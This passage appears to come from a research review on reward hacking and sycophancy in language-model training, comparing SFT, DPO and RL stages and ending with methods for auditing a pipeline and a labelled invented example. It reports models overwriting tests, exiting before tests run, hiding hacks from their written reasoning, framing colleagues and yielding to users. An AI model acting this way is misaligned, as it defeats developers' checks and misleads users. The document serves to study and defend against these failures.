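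Sampling from the current model kept the distance from the original model small, and penalties made little difference. The method in the second row is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with new samples at every step, so training with a supervised loss can have this advantage too. In the image experiment, SFT did even better than RL when the researchers used whichever perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the original model.

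RL can stay closer to the reference model than SFT does, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, and still move further from it than best-of-n does. Gao and colleagues' RL runs moved much further than best-of-n, which selects from the reference model's own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT used answers from elsewhere.

*RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, RL with pass/fail rewards converges to the policy that always passes and is closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution, perfect rejection-sampling fine-tuning would produce the same policy, which keeps the starting model's ratio of hacks to honest solutions. For example, if the starting model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and hacks 0.09% of the time, this policy hacks in less than 1% of outputs.

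Real RL runs can end up far from this ideal, as Qwen3-4B's 79% hacking rate suggests. This is partly because hacks learned on the hardest problems can spread to others. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not hacking. A small KL divergence does not guarantee honest behaviour, because learning to change one line of a test may move a model less far from its reference than learning to solve a difficult problem.

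### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

RL might also turn a narrow habit of cheating into harmful behaviour elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the best-known evidence, a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. MacDiarmid's team ran RL in coding environments that Anthropic used to train its real products. Models that learned to hack there also behaved badly on unrelated tests.

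However, the models had already been given information about the hacks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without such help. The result therefore shows what RL can do with hacks already described to a model, but is weaker evidence of RL's ability to find them.

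Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They left three loopholes in a set of difficult programming problems. One let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. The table shows the highest misalignment rate they reported in each setting, averaged over six tests.

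| How the models learned about the hacks | Models that hacked after RL | Highest average misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt described them and asked the model not to use them | All four, at most KL penalty settings | 6.4% |
| SFT on about 70,000 synthetic documents | Both Olmo models, neither GPT-OSS model | 12.8% |
| Both, because of a configuration error | All four | 14.8% |

Misalignment rates varied widely between tests. In the run that reached an average of 12.8%, the model framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one test, but its rates on the other tests were at most 5.5%. RL also cannot account for all of the misalignment, because in two of the four models, SFT on the documents raised the misalignment score before RL began. SFT on the documents alone mostly did not increase hacking unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

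A KL penalty did not reliably prevent hacking either. With a fairly strong penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described solving the problem instead. Without the penalty, its reasoning described the hack openly, and the model showed more misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the penalized model may have memorized the hack rather than reached it through reasoning.

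The RL-only project removed both the documents and the descriptions in the prompt. GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 still learned many hacks and used them more often in some new environments, but showed almost no broader misalignment. The researchers also tried a prompt that strongly forbade hacking, hoping that disobeying it would make the models misaligned. Hacking fell briefly and then rose again, and the models' scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

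The same two models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code, so they were capable of it even though this RL training did not produce it. One possibility is that documents about hacking teach a model to associate hacking with a malicious character. But the RL-only tasks were nearly all about software, and the researchers acknowledge that longer or better-tuned RL might have had a stronger effect.

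Hacking itself may still contribute to broader misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack during RL, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. Together, these experiments show that RL can produce frequent hacking without broader misalignment, and that what a model learned beforehand may affect whether hacking comes with it.

### How few comparisons are fair

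To isolate the effect of RL, researchers would train one copy of a model with a supervised method and another with RL, using the same prompts and the same faulty score, then compare the copies' true performance at equal KL divergence. Several studies come close to parts of this experiment.

| Comparison | Same data? | Same score? | Compared at equal KL? | Measured hacking or overoptimization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
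| Gao and colleagues: best-of-n and RL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues: offline and online IPO | Same labelled pairs, plus new answers online | No; the online version used an imperfect copy | Yes | Yes |
| Swamy and colleagues: DPO on fixed and new pairs | Same labelled pairs, plus new answers online | Nearly; a reward model trained on those pairs scored the new answers | No | No |
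| Shenfeld and colleagues: SFT and RL | Same prompts, different answers | No; SFT used given answers | No, but they measured it | No |
| Wang and colleagues: filtered SFT and RLVR | Same problems | Yes | No | Yes |

Gao and colleagues matched the most conditions, but they compared RL with best-of-n, which does not train the model. Wang and colleagues most directly tested supervised training against RL with a faulty check, although their RL run trained for longer. Sessa and colleagues used a supervised loss and an RL loss to train models toward the same best-of-n distribution, but they compared how well each loss raised the score, not how much reward hacking each caused.

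Matching KL divergence alone may not make a comparison fair, since Gao and colleagues found that different methods use very different amounts of it to achieve the same effect. Matching the proxy score as well would show whether RL produces more hacking for the same apparent improvement or only reaches high scores sooner. None of these studies trains a model both ways and matches all these conditions.

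## Which training stage makes models sycophantic

Researchers have measured sycophancy in the same models after each stage of training, which allows an unusually direct comparison between SFT and the stages that follow it. The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. Sharma and colleagues supported this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in many commercial assistants, and found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues report that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained on such comparisons will tend to score agreement highly, and a language model trained against it will tend to agree more.

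### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained of constant flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

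According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because a trial with a small group of users went well. Such trials measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they shared a weakness with the reward they were supposed to check.

The episode resembles the simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which training on user ratings made a model manipulative. But it is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thought the changes might have caused the problem together.

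### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common this bias is in reward models. They took factual questions from a test set by Sharma's team and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user dispute an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

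The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Some of the gap may reflect style, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and a reward model may give higher scores to an encouraging tone.

The researchers next applied best-of-n to a different model, trained with SFT but not RLHF. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others, as their covariance formula predicts. A public version of the same model that had also been trained with RL was more sycophantic than the SFT version, although its training reward may have differed from the ones in the experiment.

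Counting how often raters prefer agreement does not reveal which way a reward model will lean. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing one, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But a Bradley-Terry reward model learns log-odds, which average

$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 0.36 - 0.46 = -0.10$$

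so the correcting answers get the higher average reward. A few strong objections to false answers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that raters may be more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the misconception in a prompt will prefer the answer that repeats it. If so, thumbs-up ratings are a particularly risky source of labels, since the people who give them usually wrote the prompts.

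### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Preference training can increase sycophancy, but most of a model's sycophancy may still come from other stages. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). The first two went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. SmolLM3's preference stage used APO, a method similar to DPO.

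They used three tests, each of which measures a different kind of sycophancy:

- In SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question and the user then disputes the answer, with growing insistence and eventually with arguments and citations. The score is the rate at which the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.
- In a test by Perez and colleagues, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%.
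- ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and posts from people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
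| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

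After supervised fine-tuning, each model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92% figure understates the later stages' importance because it includes agreement that would happen by chance. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above the neutral 50% after SFT and 42.0 points above it after DPO, so SFT accounts for 83% of the excess. For OLMo 3, the excess after SFT was 68% of the final model's excess.

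The effect of SFT also depended on the kind of sycophancy. SFT greatly increased flattering personal advice, but all three models scored lower on SycEval after SFT than before any fine-tuning. The untuned models' high scores are hard to interpret, since these models often wrote malformed answers and may have changed answers out of confusion. SmolLM3 also had an intermediate training stage, after which it gave up correct answers 24.5% of the time. SFT then raised this to 53.4%.

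The largest rise in sycophancy after SFT came from RLVR, which increased OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. The older explanation does not predict this, because RLVR's automatic checks do not reward flattery. Yang and colleagues report the rise but do not explain it.

They also searched the training data for sycophancy. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly the training texts activated it. SFT and preference texts had similar average activations in two of the three models, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. For every model, the four datasets with the highest scores came from SFT.

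These measurements are only suggestive. Many of the high-scoring texts contained named characters and cheerful words such as "glad", so the direction may partly reflect a friendly tone. Comparing the amounts of data also assumes that each example has the same effect, but a preference loss depends on the difference between two answers. In all three models, the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones did.

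Yang and colleagues acknowledge another important limitation. Other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears after SFT may therefore come from another company's preference data.

### A different result for the same model

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO made OLMo 3 much more sycophantic. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proved the answer wrong. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RLVR hardly changed that rate.

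Most of the rise came from half of the DPO data, about 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6%. Six other preference losses, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised it to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

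The 0.6% is not a sign of a better model. Training on the swapped pairs taught the model to imitate a weak one, and its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its replies contained no readable answer. The rate was also low only when the user did not suggest another answer. Blank and colleagues ran six more objections that named a specific wrong option, and these gave very different results:

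| Model | User only disputes the answer | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO on the swapped Qwen pairs | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |

Most of the disagreement probably arises because the tests differ in whether the user suggests another answer. When the user named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 almost always accepted it even before DPO, so the rate had little room to rise. Yang and colleagues found only a small increase on SycEval, where the user's objections also argue for a different answer. The increase in Blank and colleagues' main test comes from a narrower behaviour, in which the model drops a correct answer even though the user has offered no alternative.

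Both studies found that these models changed in the same direction. OLMo 3's score rose by only 2 to 4 points after DPO on all three of Yang and colleagues' tests. Tülu 3 gave up correct answers slightly less often after DPO in both studies. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 7 points at the same stage, so one round of preference training can reduce one kind of sycophancy and increase another.

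Comparing checkpoints shows how sycophantic a model is before preference training begins, while retraining the model on altered preference pairs, as Blank and colleagues did, shows what effect the preference data have. Their clearest evidence comes from Tülu 3, where they kept the SFT checkpoint, DPO prompts and loss but replaced the preferred answers with Qwen3-32B's and the rejected ones with Qwen3-0.6B's. The sycophancy rate then rose to 27%, whereas with the original answers it had fallen to 7%.

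Human raters' preference for agreement cannot be the direct cause here. OLMo 3's developers labelled the Qwen pairs by a fixed rule, always marking the larger model's answer as better, and GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs. Both studies therefore count against that older explanation for this model, even though Blank and colleagues found that its preference stage more than doubled the rate of sycophancy.

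### How neutral pairs can carry sycophancy

The preference pairs in OLMo 3's DPO data don't appear to favor sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with several turns, and a user corrects a fact in only 11. A language model that judged all the pairs found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The pairs therefore mostly trained the model against endorsing false claims, but it still became more likely to give in to users.

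Blank and colleagues' explanation starts from what DPO learns when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that these two models give to an answer $y$. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, one from each model, the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

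This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward that best fits the labels is $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. This reward is high for anything the first model writes much more often than the second, whether or not that improves the answer. If training extends the reward to conversations unlike those in the data, the student will pick up any habit that distinguishes the two models. One such habit is giving in to objections, which Qwen3-32B did 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%.

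The prediction is that the student's rate depends on $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the two writers. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on answers from different pairs of models, and this log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in their rates. Here are some of the results; the student started at 12.5% in each case:

| Writer of preferred answers (its rate) | Writer of rejected answers (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
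|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |

Checking only the model that writes the preferred answers would be misleading. Qwen3-14B rarely gives in, yet a student trained to prefer its answers over Qwen3-0.6B's gave in nearly seven times as often as Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B gives in almost half the time, but training a student to prefer its answers barely changed how often the student gave in, because the model that wrote the rejected answers often gave in too.

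The last row does not fit the theory. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, so the student's rate should have fallen a little, but it nearly doubled. Among the six Qwen3 pairs in which the larger model wrote the preferred answers, the student's rate rose steadily with the ratio of the two writers' sizes. The student may be learning something else that comes with size. But size alone does not explain the OLMo 2 results, where preferring the answers of the smaller, more sycophantic model produced the more sycophantic student.

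This resembles subliminal learning, although that effect depended on the student and teacher sharing a base model. Here, the transfer occurred across model families, since OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both learned from Qwen3 models.

### Attempts to locate the signal

If a small number of pairs caused the problem, a developer could remove them. Blank and colleagues tried to find such pairs by comparing each one with the change in the model's internal activity between SFT and DPO. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work, but removing up to 60,000 had little effect on this one.

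They then tried the reverse, looking for 25,000 pairs that would make a model especially sycophantic. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, the selected pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones. The amount of data mattered more. The sycophancy rate reached 14% with 10,000 random pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, so a developer could discard 70% of the full dataset and still get about the same rate.

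Filtering worked only slightly better in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). A language-model judge labelled fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and in those pairs the sycophantic answer was more often the rejected one. Filtering with an improved detector reduced sycophancy slightly after 30,000 pairs. Penalizing individual answers in training did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only because the model learns less of everything.

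Changing the loss without changing the data worked. Fel and colleagues identified a direction for sycophancy in the SFT model's internal activity. During DPO, they penalised that direction's influence on how strongly the model favours the preferred answer. With a suitable penalty, OLMo 3 stayed close to its SFT level of sycophancy and kept nearly all of the benchmark gains from DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. However, it requires the developer to know which behaviour to look for, and the researchers tested it on the same kind of objection that Blank and colleagues had used.

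### Supervised and RL remedies

Both supervised training and RL can also reduce sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) compared the two on SmolLM3, using 1,000 true-or-false questions that each included the user's opinion. They held back 100 questions for testing and counted how often the opinion changed the model's answer.

The paper's method is a form of RL that needs no correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and each time also predicts what share of people would answer "true". The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys that favours answers that are more common than predicted. If 60% of the responses are "false" and 40% "true", but the average prediction is 45% "false" and 55% "true", each "false" receives $\ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.29$ and each "true" receives $\ln(0.40/0.55)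 = -0.32$. A second term rewards accurate predictions. Under the theory's assumptions, a response that just repeats the user's view receives a lower reward on average than an honest one.

They compared this with RL that rewards correct answers and with three published methods, all of which use correct answers:

- **Synthetic data.** SFT on questions with users' opinions attached, where the target is always the correct answer.
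- **Pinpoint tuning.** SFT that changes only the parts of the model most responsible for sycophancy.
- **SMART.** RL on lines of reasoning found by a search.

The original model changed its answer in 23% of cases under the standard prompt and in about a quarter under a second prompt that also asked for the prediction.

| Method | Type | Answers changed, standard prompt | Answers changed, second prompt | Training compute, in units of 10¹⁷ operations |
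|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | RL, no correct answers | 4% | 7% | 9.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | RL | 5% | 2% | 6.9 |
| Synthetic data | SFT | 1% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Pinpoint tuning | SFT | 3% | 19% | 0.1 |
| SMART | RL | 17% | 16% | At least 1.1 |

SFT on synthetic data did as well as the best RL methods and used about one-eightieth as much compute as the truth-serum method. With 100 test questions and one run per method, rates from 1% to 5% are too close to rank the methods. The choice depends more on whether correct answers are available, because only the truth-serum method did not need them. That method was less reliable on other models. Under the standard prompt, it hardly changed the sycophancy rate in three of the five models the researchers tried, although all five held their positions longer in a separate test with repeated objections.

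This measure of sycophancy can also be misleading. In one failed run, Mytsyk and colleagues removed the reward for accurate predictions, and the model began giving the same answer to almost every question. Under the second prompt, its sycophancy score improved by 24 points because its answers rarely changed when the user's opinion was added, but its accuracy with that opinion present fell by 25 points.

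### Reward hacking or imitation

Sycophancy is reward hacking when the training score favours it but the developers wanted something else. If OpenAI's account is right, the GPT-4o update is an example, because users' ratings rewarded flattery that the company did not want. The definition also fits the cases where Shapira and colleagues' reward models gave a higher score to agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to people's preferences, which they say the reward model learned correctly. Both descriptions can be true, because a reward model can predict people's ratings well and still be a poor proxy for accuracy.

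Supervised fine-tuning on fixed texts gives a model no score to exploit, so a model that becomes more sycophantic during this stage is imitating its data. If another model wrote the data, that model may have learned sycophancy by reward hacking. Comparing Yang and colleagues' checkpoints cannot show whether the sycophancy in the data came from such a model or from human writers.

The rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy after DPO is harder to classify. The closest match is missing data, since the labels covered almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact. The model was not exploiting a bias towards agreement in the labels, because they did not favour sycophancy in the pairs where a judge could see it. It was also not simply copying the preferred answers, since SFT on the same answers had less than half the effect, and some student models gave in far more often than either of the models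 whose answers they learned from. Showing the original judge a conversation in which the model abandons a correct answer would help settle the question.

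## How to check a training pipeline for reward hacking, and what reduces it

OLMo 3's preference pairs looked harmless but made the model give in to users more often, so reading the training data isn't enough to rule out problems. A developer also has to measure how each training stage changes the model's behavior. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

### List every score

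Checking a pipeline for reward hacking involves listing every point where a score determines which outputs a model trains on, how much weight they get, or which output a user sees. The list includes filters on a teacher model's answers, the choice of training problems and of which checkpoint to release, and any best-of-n sampling in the finished product.

Checks for reward hacking can easily overlook how the training problems were chosen. Developers often keep problems that a model solves sometimes but not always. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent, gives the example of an impossible task that requires an invalid tool. A model might pass it in one of 16 attempts by reading the database behind the tool, and this filter would then keep the task as hard but solvable. The agent's developers therefore apply the same safeguards when selecting data as during RL.

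This step has found a problem if the list includes a score that the model's output can change, such as the result of tests in a file the model can edit. Another problem is a score used both to train the model and to decide whether it is good enough to release, as user ratings were in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The list will miss any scores that another company used to train the teacher model.

### Estimate how strongly each score selects

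For best-of-n, the numbers to record are n and the number of rounds. For a pass/fail filter, the number to record is the share of outputs kept, measured separately for easy and hard prompts. If a share $p$ passes, the filter can make a hack at most about $1/p$ times as common. For RL, the numbers to record are the KL divergence from the reference model and the total number of outputs in the run. Multiplying that total by the starting rate of hacking gives the number of hacks the run would reward even if the model never changed. If that number is well above one, RL will probably find the hack.

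This estimate doesn't predict when hacking will become widespread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on coding problems and noted the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. Models that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner when they generated more outputs per problem or when they trained on easy problems before hard ones.

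One simulator tracks the chance that the model answers each problem correctly, hacks it or does something else, and uses earlier runs to estimate how these chances change. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical takeover step for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. However, it needs earlier runs on the same problems and a way to recognize the hacks.

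### Audit what the filter kept

One way to find hacks that passed the filter is to sample the kept data separately for easy and hard prompts, then test each sample with a check the filter did not use. If a sample of $m$ outputs contains no hacks, the true rate is probably below $3/m$, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean outputs.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined the SFT data behind an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The agent's developers had kept 5,016 recorded attempts because their code changes passed the tests. Rajan set aside changes identical to the reference fix, then ran 873 of the others and the reference fix on the same new inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the change behaved differently from the reference fix on an input that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different ordering.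 A language model labeled 6.9% of the 873 changes as wrong fixes, and a second model's review gave a somewhat higher figure. No person checked these labels. One of the wrong fixes detected the random numbers used in the test and looked up the answers in a table.

That is several times the 1.2% share of hacks that was enough to lead to hacking in *Countdown-Code*. But an ordinary mistake that passes a weak test may not teach a model to cheat.

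A developer can also audit the tests before training by asking a strong model to write wrong solutions that pass. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that a plausible wrong solution earned full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks. The result depends on which model writes the solutions. In Rajan's tests on 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 22.4% of them with a change that differed from the reference, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. When Rajan withheld the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its supposed exploits were actually the correct fix.

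Tests that reject correct work can also encourage reward hacking, since a hack may be the only thing that passes them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found such a test in 55% of the tasks it judged from SWE-Gym, a public training set. Training on audited tasks raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points, while filtering the original tasks by pass rate produced no such gain.

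Held-out tests are an imperfect second check for reward hacking. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of hacking by coding agents, three of Claude Code's solutions used a shortcut that passed both the visible and held-out tests. Some legitimate solutions failed the held-out tests because they were too slow or mishandled an unusual case.

A second language-model judge may miss the same hacks as the first. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B while a judge penalized suspected hacks. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34% on the same outputs.

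### Track the proxy and the true objective

At every checkpoint, developers can measure the proxy, the true objective and the share of outputs that pass only because of a loophole. The warning sign is a proxy score that keeps rising after the true objective has levelled off or started to fall.

Combining several goals into one number can hide reward hacking. In another of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote short biographies and earned points for detail, correctness and quality, with detail counting double. After training, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that were correct fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The total score rose from 0.96 to 1.46 even with detail counted only once.

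Checkpoints can also look clean when a model is about to start hacking. EleutherAI tried to detect this early in GPT-OSS 20B. The group fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacks without any reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning for each problem. They gave the opening words $z$ to the original model and recorded whether it went on to hack ($E=1$) or not ($E=0$). With $m$ attempts, the estimated rate of hacking is

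$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original model and the copy give to those words. The fraction corrects for the copy's greater tendency to start reasoning about hacks.

Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. But after a few checkpoints, their trend perfectly separated the types of hack that later became common from those that did not. The test was easy, though, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on hacks from models trained on other data. It also used only SFT. Most of the earliest hacks came without any reasoning about cheating, so a developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have missed them.

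Developers can test their monitoring by planting a flaw for it to catch. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this by giving a language-model judge known biases, which made it possible to see when hacking began. An AI agent built to search training logs then located that point better than general coding agents. This method tests only whether the monitoring can catch the kind of flaw that was planted.

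### Rerun a stage without its score

Developers can test what a score contributes by repeating the training stage with a substitute for the score. A filter can keep the same number of outputs, chosen at random. Preference training can use random or reversed labels, as the OLMo 3 experiment did. If the unwanted behaviour appears with the real score but not with the substitute, the score is responsible. If it appears with both, the cause is probably in the prompts, the outputs or an earlier stage.

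Training with random rewards can still change a model's accuracy. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty checks in RLVR, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the RL algorithm amplified behaviors the Qwen model already had. Another is that the test problems were in its training data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the Qwen model could complete the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced unstable results, and reversed rewards made accuracy collapse.

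The control run should start from the same checkpoint as the real run and use fresh test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo 2 checkpoints ended up with different results after training on identical outputs with identical random rewards. Rerunning only one stage can miss a problem that takes two stages to appear, so the control run should include the later stages too.

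### An invented example

Everything in this example, including the numbers, is made up. A team trains a coding model in three stages:

1. A teacher model writes four solutions to each of 8,000 easy and 4,000 hard problems. The team runs the tests, keeps one passing solution for every problem that has one, and fine-tunes its own model on these.
2. The model writes two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, a language-model judge picks the better one, and the team applies DPO to the pairs.
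3. The team runs RLVR for 300 steps with 512 outputs per step. The tests are the same as in stage 1, and a solution can overwrite them.

All three stages use a score. The tests pass 80% of the teacher's solutions to easy problems and 7.5% of its solutions to hard ones, so filtering by those tests can make hacks about 1.25 times as common on easy problems and about 13 times as common on hard ones. Choosing the better of two answers can at most double the rate of a behaviour.

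The SFT data contain 8,000 easy solutions and 1,000 hard ones. A second set of tests, which solutions cannot overwrite, reveals 40 hacks among the easy solutions (0.5%) and 140 among the hard ones (14%). A random sample of 100 solutions from the whole dataset would include about two hacks, which a reviewer might dismiss as accidents, while a random sample of 100 hard solutions would include about 14.

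The team then tests each checkpoint on 1,000 new problems, 800 easy and 200 hard, with one output per problem:

| Checkpoint | Passes the original tests | Solves the problem | Hacks on easy problems | Hacks on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 330 | 330 | 0 | 0 |
| After SFT | 461 | 460 | 0 | 1 |
| After DPO | 481 | 480 | 0 | 1 |
| RLVR, step 100 | 578 | 544 | 8 | 26 |
| RLVR, step 300 | 850 | 410 | 280 | 160 |

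Going by this table alone, the team would blame RLVR. But at one hack per 1,000 outputs, RLVR on a similar mix of problems starts out rewarding a hack about every second step. The team reruns parts of the recipe, each time continuing to the end of RLVR:

| Change | Passes the original tests | Solves the problem | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 410 | 440 |
| Remove the 180 hacks from the SFT data | 606 | 600 | 6 |
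| Assign the DPO labels at random | 835 | 400 | 435 |
| Assign the RLVR rewards at random | 477 | 475 | 2 |
| Stop solutions from overwriting the tests during RLVR | 596 | 595 | 1 |

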